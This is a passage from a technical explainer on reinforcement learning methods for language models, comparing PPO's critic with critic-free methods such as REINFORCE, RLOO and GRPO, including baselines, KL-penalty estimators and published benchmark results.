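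The comparison between VinePPO and PPO is good evidence that accurate values are useful and that PPO's trained critic did not supply them. It slightly overstates the effect of accuracy alone, because PPO with λ = 1 compared each value with the final reward, while VinePPO compared it with the value of the next step, which is less noisy. Solutions also had at most 1,024 tokens. The computation VinePPO needs grows quickly with solution length, because there are more steps to evaluate and more text to generate from each.

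### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a newer model and called it value flattening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems and checked the critic's predictions at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses, using 128 to 256 continuations per point to estimate the true chance of success. That chance often jumped or dropped sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

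The team also trained a critic on a simple maze game with a slippery floor, where the value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. As the maze grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. This may be partly because the training settings stayed the same, so the critic was trained on less experience of each square in larger mazes.

Li and colleagues point to two causes. With λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target $R$, and the critic's loss splits into two parts:

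$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the response. The last term penalises any variation within the response. For predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and a reward of 1, the loss is 0.363, of which 0.042 comes from the variation. A critic that predicted 0.43 at all three tokens would have a lower loss on this response.

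This penalty can explain only part of the difficulty. Over enough responses, predictions that rise before successes and fall before failures reduce the loss by more than their variation adds to it, so the true values still give the lowest average loss. But training data are limited. A batch of 512 responses with up to 8,192 tokens each can contain four million targets, but only 512 separate outcomes.

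The other cause is that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so the critic represents them similarly and they produce similar gradients. Thousands of tokens therefore push the critic in almost the same direction, towards the same outcome, which tends to make its predictions for them alike.

The team's remedy, called SP³O, trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy trains as before. The critic's squared error against the sampled values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points.

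| Average accuracy | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, seven maths tests | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| 4 billion parameters, six other reasoning tests | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, seven maths tests | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, six other reasoning tests | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The smaller model gained 8 points over PPO in maths, but the larger one gained only 2. Using four or eight points in the response worked about as well as using three, while using 16 or 64 performed about like ordinary PPO. The extra point near the end of long responses had a surprisingly large effect on repetition, reducing it from 18.3% to 1.1%.

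One ablation is hard to reconcile with the proposed causes. When the team chose the three points at random, accuracy on the maths tests was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Yet three random points reduce the penalty on variation as much as three fixed ones, and they are rarely close together in a response of several thousand tokens. The benefit must depend on something else about the fixed positions, perhaps the guarantee that every response trains the critic near its end.

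## How do REINFORCE and RLOO work without a critic?

REINFORCE and RLOO treat the whole response as one action, so they need no predictions for unfinished text and only have to estimate the baseline. Ouyang's team described the task in the same way, as a bandit problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), also uses this framing, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

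### The REINFORCE gradient

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE for small networks whose units produce random outputs. To apply it to a language model, first subtract the KL penalty for the whole response from its score:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

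The aim is to maximise the average of $\tilde R$ over the responses the policy might write, which is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\tilde R(x,y)$. Nobody can compute this sum, since it runs over every possible text. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is itself an average over responses:

$$g = \sum_y \tilde R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\tilde R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\tilde R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

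REINFORCE estimates the gradient of the average score by sampling. The language model generates a response, a scorer rates it, and the update raises the response's log-probability in proportion to the score. This doesn't require a formula for how the score depends on the text, so the scorer can be a reward model, a program or a person.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in it gets the same weight. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) compares REINFORCE with supervised fine-tuning on a model's own best samples, which gives every sample that passes the filter a weight of one and discards the rest. REINFORCE keeps all the samples and gives the poor ones a small or negative weight.

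### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

With positive scores and no baseline, REINFORCE makes every sampled response more likely, including the bad ones. Williams gives the simple example of a single unit with two possible outputs, both of which earn a positive reward. Each update makes the sampled output more likely. The unit moves towards the better output on average, but if it happens to sample the worse one repeatedly, it can settle on that output permanently. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update moves the unit towards the better output.

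The earlier proof that a baseline $b$ leaves the average gradient unchanged carries over from single tokens to whole responses. The probabilities of all possible responses also sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}_y[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt. It may even be random, as long as its randomness is independent of the response, because then its average takes the place of $b$ and still multiplies zero. (The same identity takes care of a detail in the derivation above. The KL penalty inside $\tilde R$ also contains $\theta$, but differentiating it adds only $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_y[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, which is zero.)

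The baseline should not depend on the response being scored. In the extreme case, where the baseline is that response's own score, every weight would be zero and the policy would never learn.

Williams points out that the theorem does not specify which baseline to choose. A common choice is a moving average of past rewards, which takes almost no computation but ignores the prompt. Suppose the policy solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The moving average settles near 0.5, so a success has a weight of about +0.5 whether the problem was easy or hard. With each prompt's own average reward as its baseline, a success has a weight of +0.1 on an easy problem and +0.9 on a hard one. The average squared weight, a rough measure of noise, falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

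### The leave-one-out baseline

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, gets a baseline for each prompt by sampling several responses to it. Each response's baseline is the average score of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j,$$

where $k$ is the number of responses and $R_i$ is the penalised score of response $i$. The other responses are independent samples, so the condition in the proof holds and the gradient stays unbiased. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied the method to the travelling salesman problem, training a network to propose short tours of 20 points. In a longer follow-up, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, credit the underlying idea to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

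Suppose four responses to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the other three | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Advantage | 2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| Distance from the group mean of 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

Each advantage is 4/3 of the distance from the group mean. In general,

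$$A_i = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of all $k$ scores. Subtracting the plain group mean therefore breaks the rule against using a response's own score, but does little harm. It shrinks the average gradient to $(k-1)/k$ of its proper size, or three-quarters for four responses, without changing its direction. (GRPO's advantages also start from the distance to the group mean.)

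With two responses, each response's advantage is its score minus the other's. RLOO therefore raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, weighting both changes by the difference between the scores, so equal scores produce no update.

A baseline averaged from only a few samples is noisy. If the scores for one prompt have variance $\sigma^2$ and we sample $k$ responses, each leave-one-out advantage has variance $\sigma^2k/(k-1)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for two responses and $1.33\sigma^2$ for four. A perfect critic's estimate at the start of the response would reduce the variance to $\sigma^2$, so most of the possible reduction comes from the first few samples.

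In the 2020 experiments, Kool and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient estimates on a small image model, using four samples per estimate. The logarithm of the variance was 13.81 for plain REINFORCE and 7.06 with the leave-one-out baseline, which means the variance fell more than a hundredfold. They also developed a more complex estimator that never draws the same sample twice. It was clearly better when samples were often identical, but about equal when they were varied. Long responses from a language model are rarely identical, so using the simpler leave-one-out baseline loses little there.

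RLOO's baseline doesn't require training a separate network, but it does require generating extra responses for each prompt. RLOO also trains on all of these responses.

### The argument against PPO

Kool's team worked on small problems. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere made the case for using the method on large language models. They argued that PPO's main components protect against dangers that hardly arise when training starts from a good language model.

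PPO's critic and its λ below 1 reduce noise but add some bias. That trade-off is worthwhile for a robot controller that starts from random weights, but less so for a fine-tuned language model, which already puts most of its probability on a few continuations. In one 7-billion-parameter Llama model, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had over 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

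Gradients are less noisy when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and gives the first probability $p$. The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the first token's logit has an average square of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.048 when $p$ is 0.95. Tokens the model is confident about therefore add little noise, whatever the score.

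To test whether the remaining noise matters, Ahmadian's team trained the Llama model with PPO at λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. This supports their conclusion for that critic, but the bias at low λ comes from the critic's errors, so a better critic would cause less bias. Yuan's later results with a pre-trained critic, where a policy λ slightly below 1 did best, suggest that reducing noise helps if the critic is good enough.

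Clipping also mattered little. It affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it, along with the clip on the critic's loss, slightly improved the reward if anything. However, the team took only two gradient steps on each batch, with a small learning rate, and clipping can only take effect on the second step. Stiennon's four passes over each batch gave the ratios more time to drift. The result shows that clipping is unnecessary when the policy trains on nearly fresh text, a narrower claim than the paper's heading that it is rarely necessary in RLHF.

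Finally, Ahmadian and colleagues question the need to model generation token by token. Each new token changes the text in a completely predictable way, and the reward model scores only the finished response. They conclude that estimating values for partial responses is an unnecessary complication, and that one can optimise the full response's score directly.

### The experiments

The team compared the methods on two datasets. TL;DR is the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon's project, and Anthropic-HH is a collection of conversations in which people compared a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Pythia 6.9B on both and Llama 7B on Anthropic-HH only. In each of these three settings, all the methods except DPO used the same reward model.

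For each method, the team took the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts. GPT-4 then compared that checkpoint's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the dataset's reference summaries or preferred answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Critic | Responses per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
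| Vanilla policy gradient | Yes | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | No | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO | No | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO | No | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT | No | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| RAFT | No | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| DPO | No | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

"Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or importance ratios. It still trains a critic and uses the critic's predictions as the baseline at each token. RAFT samples several responses and fine-tunes the model only on the best one.

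With four responses per prompt, RLOO beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. The 32.1-point gap was on Anthropic-HH with Llama, where switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic, added 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average added 3.0, and switching to RLOO added the last 8.8. On TL;DR, removing the critic added 0.3 points, well within the sampling error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that this critic was not worth training, since a moving average did as well. It is weaker evidence that a critic does harm when λ is 1.

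The paper's cleanest comparison is between RLOO and RAFT, because both methods had the same number of responses and neither had a critic. RLOO won all six pairings, and with two responses it roughly matched or beat RAFT with four. RAFT uses a bad response only to identify the best one, while RLOO also lowers the bad response's probability.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 or 5 to the reward model's output reduced RAFT's reward much more than RLOO's, since noise can easily change which response ranks first. When β was raised to between 0.25 and 1, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and still ended up further from the reference model.

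Sampling four responses instead of two raised RLOO's average over the three settings only from 61.3 to 61.9, and on Anthropic-HH with Pythia, RLOO did better with two. These results fit the arithmetic on baseline noise, but chance could also explain them, because the table doesn't report the spread across random seeds.

### Was the PPO baseline sound?

The PPO results look like a failed run, at least on Anthropic-HH. The Llama model trained with PPO averaged 16.5 tokens per answer, or about a dozen words, which is very little for an assistant answering open questions. Answers averaged 39.1 tokens with vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 with REINFORCE and 60.6 with RLOO using four responses.

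Win rates followed length closely in this setting.

| Method | Average length in tokens | Win rate, HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 61.9 |

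The win rate rises with each increase in length up to about 60 tokens. GPT-4 may prefer longer answers, or very short answers may be less helpful, and the paper has no comparison at equal length to separate the two explanations. GPT-4's preferences cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO also earned a lower test reward than the other methods, even though it was optimising for reward.

The collapse resembles the one that Yuan's team later traced to a badly initialised critic combined with λ = 0.95. Setting λ to 1 removes the bias towards stopping early. The vanilla policy gradient uses λ = 1, and the model trained with it wrote answers more than twice as long. Nobody has checked whether the same combination caused the collapse in Ahmadian's runs, but it would explain why most of the improvement on Llama came before the critic was removed.

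Tuning may have contributed. The team tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and used $10^{-6}$ for everything. That was the smallest value in either search, so a still smaller one might have suited PPO better. On TL;DR, where the gap was narrower, there is also an outside reference point. Huang's best PPO run with the same model and dataset reached a win rate of nearly 80%. The judge there was GPT-3.5, so the figure is not directly comparable with Ahmadian's 67.6, but it suggests that PPO could do better than it did here. (Later studies have compared the simpler methods with carefully tuned PPO.)

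RLOO also had more data than PPO. Both trained for the same number of steps, but RLOO generated four responses per prompt and PPO generated one. The fairer comparison is between PPO and REINFORCE with a moving average, which also generated one response per prompt. REINFORCE still beat PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 rather than people to judge the outputs, and they acknowledge that they did not check its verdicts against human preferences. They also did not study over-optimisation. This matters because the method's main claimed advantage is raising the reward more effectively, and a policy that raises the reward faster will sooner reach the point where the reward model stops being reliable. GPT-4's verdicts mostly matched the reward model's ranking of the methods, so there is no sign of over-optimisation here.

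The paper makes a good case that a team can drop the critic for short responses without getting worse results. The margin by which PPO lost, especially the 32 points on Llama, reflects that particular PPO run more than the algorithm.

### ReMax and REINFORCE++

ReMax, which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, differs from RLOO mainly in where the baseline comes from. The policy writes one extra response greedily, always choosing the most likely token, and the score of that response is the baseline. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current policy, so it satisfies the condition in the proof. Researchers had already used the same idea for image captions, and Kool and colleagues compared their method with it on the travelling salesman problem. Ahmadian's team preferred RLOO because ReMax does not train on the greedy response.

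REINFORCE++, which Jian Hu introduced in 2025, needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the mean score across all prompts in the batch from each response's score, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping and token-level KL penalty. Each response's own score is part of the batch mean, but in a batch of several hundred this shrinks the gradient by well under 1%. Like a moving average, the batch mean doesn't adjust for how hard each prompt is.

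The table shows each baseline applied to the same four rewards, assuming the greedy response is correct and the average reward is 0.6, both in the batch and over training.

| Method | Baseline | Advantages for rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6, 0.4 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, 0.67 |
| ReMax | Score of the greedy response | 0, −1, −1, 0 |
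| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean, then division by the standard deviation | 0.82, −1.22, −1.22, 0.82 |

ReMax learns only from the mistakes in this example. If the greedy response had been wrong, it would have learned only from the successes, with advantages of 1, 0, 0 and 1. In both cases, the updates average out correctly over many prompts.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

Traditional reinforcement learning theory suggests that methods without a critic should struggle when a decision affects the reward only many steps later. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these methods work on language models anyway because the ordinary training computation already carries information about value, even though no network predicts it.

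The argument starts from the idealised assumption that every step of generating text is a smooth function. One could then calculate $c_t$, the sensitivity of the final reward to small changes in the language model's internal state $h_t$ at token $t$. Averaged over the ways the text might continue, $c_t$ is the slope of the value function, which gives the direction in which to move $h_t$ to raise the expected reward. A critic estimates the value itself, whereas backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, would provide the slope without a critic.

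In a real language model, choosing a token is a jump with no slope, so this chain breaks at every step. But a transformer also has a path around the break. Through its attention mechanism, each later token reads the internal states of earlier ones directly, so gradients from later tokens flow back to them. Ignoring clipping, the signal that reaches token $t$ is

$$\hat c_t = A_t\,\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial h_t} + J_t^{\top}\,\hat c_{t+1},$$

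where $A_t$ is the advantage and $J_t$ describes how the state at token $t$ affects the next one through attention. This has the same form as the calculation in the smooth model. The part that goes through the sampled token is missing, and the authors bound its size by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|V|}$, where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that token and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. With 32,000 tokens, the square root is about 0.1 when the entropy is 0.1 nats and 0.31 when it is 1 nat. The approximation is therefore best where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

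From this they predict that reinforcement learning will help a model most when the usable value signal and the headroom are both large. Headroom is how much reward the model could gain by favouring the better responses it already produces. They tested the prediction on 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, an open model. Each checkpoint had to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from its prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right label. They trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates. The predicted gains had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gains. Adding each checkpoint's starting reward to the prediction gave a correlation of about 0.73 with its final reward.

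Asadulaev and colleagues call this setup "partially toy-like". The answer is a single token, so there is no long chain of decisions over which to assign credit, and their main claim remains largely untested.

A further difficulty for the hypothesis is that REINFORCE and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage. $A_t$ is then a common factor in the formula, and the terms it multiplies depend only on the text and the model. Attention therefore routes the signal in the same way whether the response succeeded or failed, and the reward determines only the signal's sign and size. The bound is also loosest at high-entropy tokens, where the model is choosing between real alternatives and credit assignment matters most. The hypothesis could still explain why some checkpoints are easier to train than others, but not why dropping the critic does so little harm, since the policy's gradients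 pass through the same attention layers in PPO.

### What one score per response cannot do

REINFORCE and RLOO use a single score for the whole response, so good and bad steps get the same credit. They make all ten steps of a solution less likely when nine are correct and the last has an arithmetic slip, and they reinforce a mistake if the solution still reaches the right answer. Williams reported in 1992 that REINFORCE was especially slow on tasks with a delayed reward, which he found unsurprising because the algorithm spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past steps.

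The errors cancel out over many samples because the gradient estimate is unbiased. Suppose the policy tries each of two approaches to a problem half the time. The first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the baseline is 0.5. A response that uses the first approach has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, with an average of +0.1. It takes about 24 such responses for the noise in their average to shrink to 0.1, the size of the signal. If the success rates are 51% and 49%, it takes about 2,500.

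An exact critic would need far fewer. It would predict 0.5 before the choice and 0.6 after the model chose the first approach, so with λ = 0, choosing that approach would have an advantage of +0.1 every time. Kazemnejad's team obtained this kind of advantage by sampling extra continuations at each step, but their trained critic mostly failed to provide it.

Using one score for a whole response is a bigger drawback when the response is longer and more of the decisions in it affect the score. The responses in Ahmadian et al.'s experiments were about 60 tokens long and received no intermediate rewards, so a method that judged individual steps had little room to do better. In a solution of several thousand tokens, one score has to cover far more decisions.

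## How does GRPO work, and how does it differ from PPO and RLOO?

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and normally gives every token in a response the same credit, as RLOO does, but it keeps PPO's clipped objective. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it at the Chinese company DeepSeek to train a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They objected that PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy, takes a lot of memory and computation and is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. They also thought GRPO's comparison of responses to the same question suited reward models, which learn from such comparisons.

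### One training step

The policy generates a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and a reward model or a program gives each one a score $R_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score $\bar R$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets $A_i$ as its advantage. The scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 from the RLOO example have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The policy then trains on the group by maximising

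$$L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big],$$

averaged over prompts. Here $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of its token $t$, and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. The clipping works exactly as in PPO. The division by $T_i$ has no counterpart in RLOO, which simply adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. It means that a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response with the same advantage.

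DeepSeekMath's main run updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect and the method amounted to REINFORCE with normalised rewards and a KL term. With several updates per batch, the ratio becomes an approximation. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an exact correction for token $t$ would multiply the ratios of all tokens up to $t$, but GRPO, like PPO, uses only the ratio for token $t$ itself.

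Shao and colleagues also tried a version that scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages. This version did better than scoring only the outcome, but it needs a reward model that can score individual steps.

### How close GRPO is to RLOO

For the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, RLOO's advantages are 2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and 2/3. GRPO's are exactly 1.5 times as large. For any group of scores that are not all equal,

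$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{G-1}{G\,\sigma}\,A_i^{\text{RLOO}}.$$

The factor $(G-1)/G$ is the same for every prompt, so a different learning rate can absorb it. The standard deviation $\sigma$, however, differs from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that dividing by $\sigma$ is the only step in computing the advantage that changes what the training optimises. If only one of the four responses is correct, RLOO's advantages are 1 for that response and −1/3 for the others, while GRPO's are 1.73 and −0.58. The advantages for one prompt are in the same proportion under both methods, but GRPO gives relatively more weight to prompts whose scores vary little, which can bias training.

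DeepSeek later dropped the division by the standard deviation. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean, so its advantages are the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

The table compares PPO as the OpenAI teams used it, RLOO as Ahmadian's team used it and GRPO as DeepSeekMath introduced it.

| | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the baseline | Critic's prediction at each token | Mean score of the other responses | Mean score of the whole group, followed by division by σ |
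| Unit of action | Token | Whole response | Token for the ratio and clipping, whole response for the advantage |
| Clipping | Yes | No | Yes |
| Place of the KL term | In the reward, token by token | In the reward, for the whole response | In the loss, token by token |
| Networks trained | Policy and critic | Policy | Policy |
| Samples per prompt | Usually 1 | 2 or 4 | 64 |

### Moving the KL term into the loss

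PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty passes through the critic and GAE before it reaches the policy. GRPO instead subtracts the KL term directly from the objective. Shao and colleagues did this to keep the advantages simple to calculate. With a reward of 1 or 0, for instance, the advantages depend only on how many responses were correct, not on how far each one has drifted from the reference model.

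The estimate for one token is

$$D = q - 1 - \log q, \qquad q = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This is the term that made training collapse when it replaced PPO's usual $-\log q$ in the reward. Researchers call it K3 and call $-\log q$ K1, after a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, PPO's lead author. K3 is K1 plus $q-1$, which averages zero because the average of $q$ over the policy's own tokens is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) = 1$.

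K3 is usually less noisy than K1. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The true KL divergence is 0.31. K1 is 1.39 if the policy samples the first token and −0.41 if it samples the second, whereas K3 is 0.64 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, later gave another reason for the move. It argues that a penalty inside the reward may discourage long responses. PPO maximises the total reward, so the penalties of all the tokens add up. Suppose the policy differs from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.001, the value used for R1. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.05 of its reward of 1, but one of 10,000 tokens loses 0.5. If longer reasoning makes the answers correct, this penalty works against it.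 GRPO's loss averages over the tokens of a response, so the KL term is about the same size for both answers.

The arithmetic is correct, but the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses does grow with every token at which they differ, so the length penalty isn't a flaw in PPO's implementation. A method that removes the pressure on length no longer penalises that divergence.

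### Is it the gradient of the KL?

The policy's probabilities appear in the formula for the KL divergence and also determine which tokens the average runs over. Differentiating the estimate for an already sampled token captures only the first of these effects. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an unbiased estimate of the KL can therefore give a biased gradient.

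K1 is the extreme case. Its derivative is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages zero, so K1 in the loss adds noise and no restraint at all. For K3, the derivative is

$$\nabla_\theta D = (1-q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The 1 again contributes nothing on average. The remaining term averages to $-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)$, which is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. So all of K3's restraining effect comes from the term $q-1$, which was added only to reduce noise.

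Both versions of the KL are zero when the models agree, but otherwise they restrain the policy differently. Minimising the intended KL means weighting the gradient of each token's log-probability by $\log q$, whereas GRPO weights it by $q-1$, as DeepSeekMath's appendix shows.

| Policy's probability compared with the reference model's | $q$ | Intended weight, $\log q$ | GRPO's weight, $q-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
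| 100 times lower | 100 | 4.61 | 99 |
| 4 times lower | 4 | 1.39 | 3 |
| Equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times higher | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| 100 times higher | 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.99 |

For small changes, the weights are nearly equal. But if the policy has made a token far more likely than it is under the reference model, GRPO's pull back towards the reference never exceeds β. If the policy has made a token far less likely, the pull has no upper limit. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that these very large weights cause noisy updates that can make training unstable.

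The two penalties also lead to different final policies. Tang and Munos give the best policy under the swapped KL penalty as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\beta/(\lambda^* - R(y))$, where the constant $\lambda^*$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are correct and score 1, the rest score 0, and β is 0.05. The best policy under the intended penalty multiplies the odds of a correct response by nearly 500 million. Under the swapped penalty, it multiplies them by about 40, which leaves 2.4% of responses incorrect.

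That calculation treats a response as a single choice. Tang and Munos identify a further gap for text. A token can lead to later text where the two models differ widely, and a loss computed token by token doesn't penalize the earlier token for this. A penalty in the reward does, because each token's return includes the penalties that follow it. These accumulated penalties also discourage length, so the effect DeepSeek wanted to avoid is part of the exact gradient.

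The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* suggest that the bias lowers accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths with RLOO's baseline and varied only the KL term. K3 in the loss was stable, unlike K1 in the loss, but it led to lower accuracy than K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and by 16% on maths and 4% on the sciences for Llama. Part of the gap could come from a difference in how strongly the two penalties restrain the policy, since the same β does not guarantee the same restraint. The responses also had at most 1,024 tokens, too few to test DeepSeek's argument about length.

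*DeepSeek-V3.2* contains a neat correction, which multiplies K3 by the importance ratio $\rho$. On fresh text the ratio is 1, but its gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so by the product rule

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho D) = \big[(q-1-\log q) + (1-q)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = -\log q\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

This is the correct gradient for each token's KL, though it ignores the token's effect on later tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still differentiates plain K3, and recommends putting the KL term in the reward until libraries adopt the correction.

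How much this matters depends on β. DeepSeekMath used 0.04 and R1 used 0.001. At R1's value, GRPO's pull on an overused token is at most a thousandth of a typical advantage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for maths.

### What DeepSeekMath showed

Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, which they had already fine-tuned on 776,000 worked solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on about 144,000 questions from that data, related to two standard tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The policy generated 64 solutions of up to 1,024 tokens for each question. A learned reward model scored them, although the answers to such questions can usually be checked by rule.

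| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The reinforcement learning stage included no questions for the two Chinese tests, so the gains carried over to another language.

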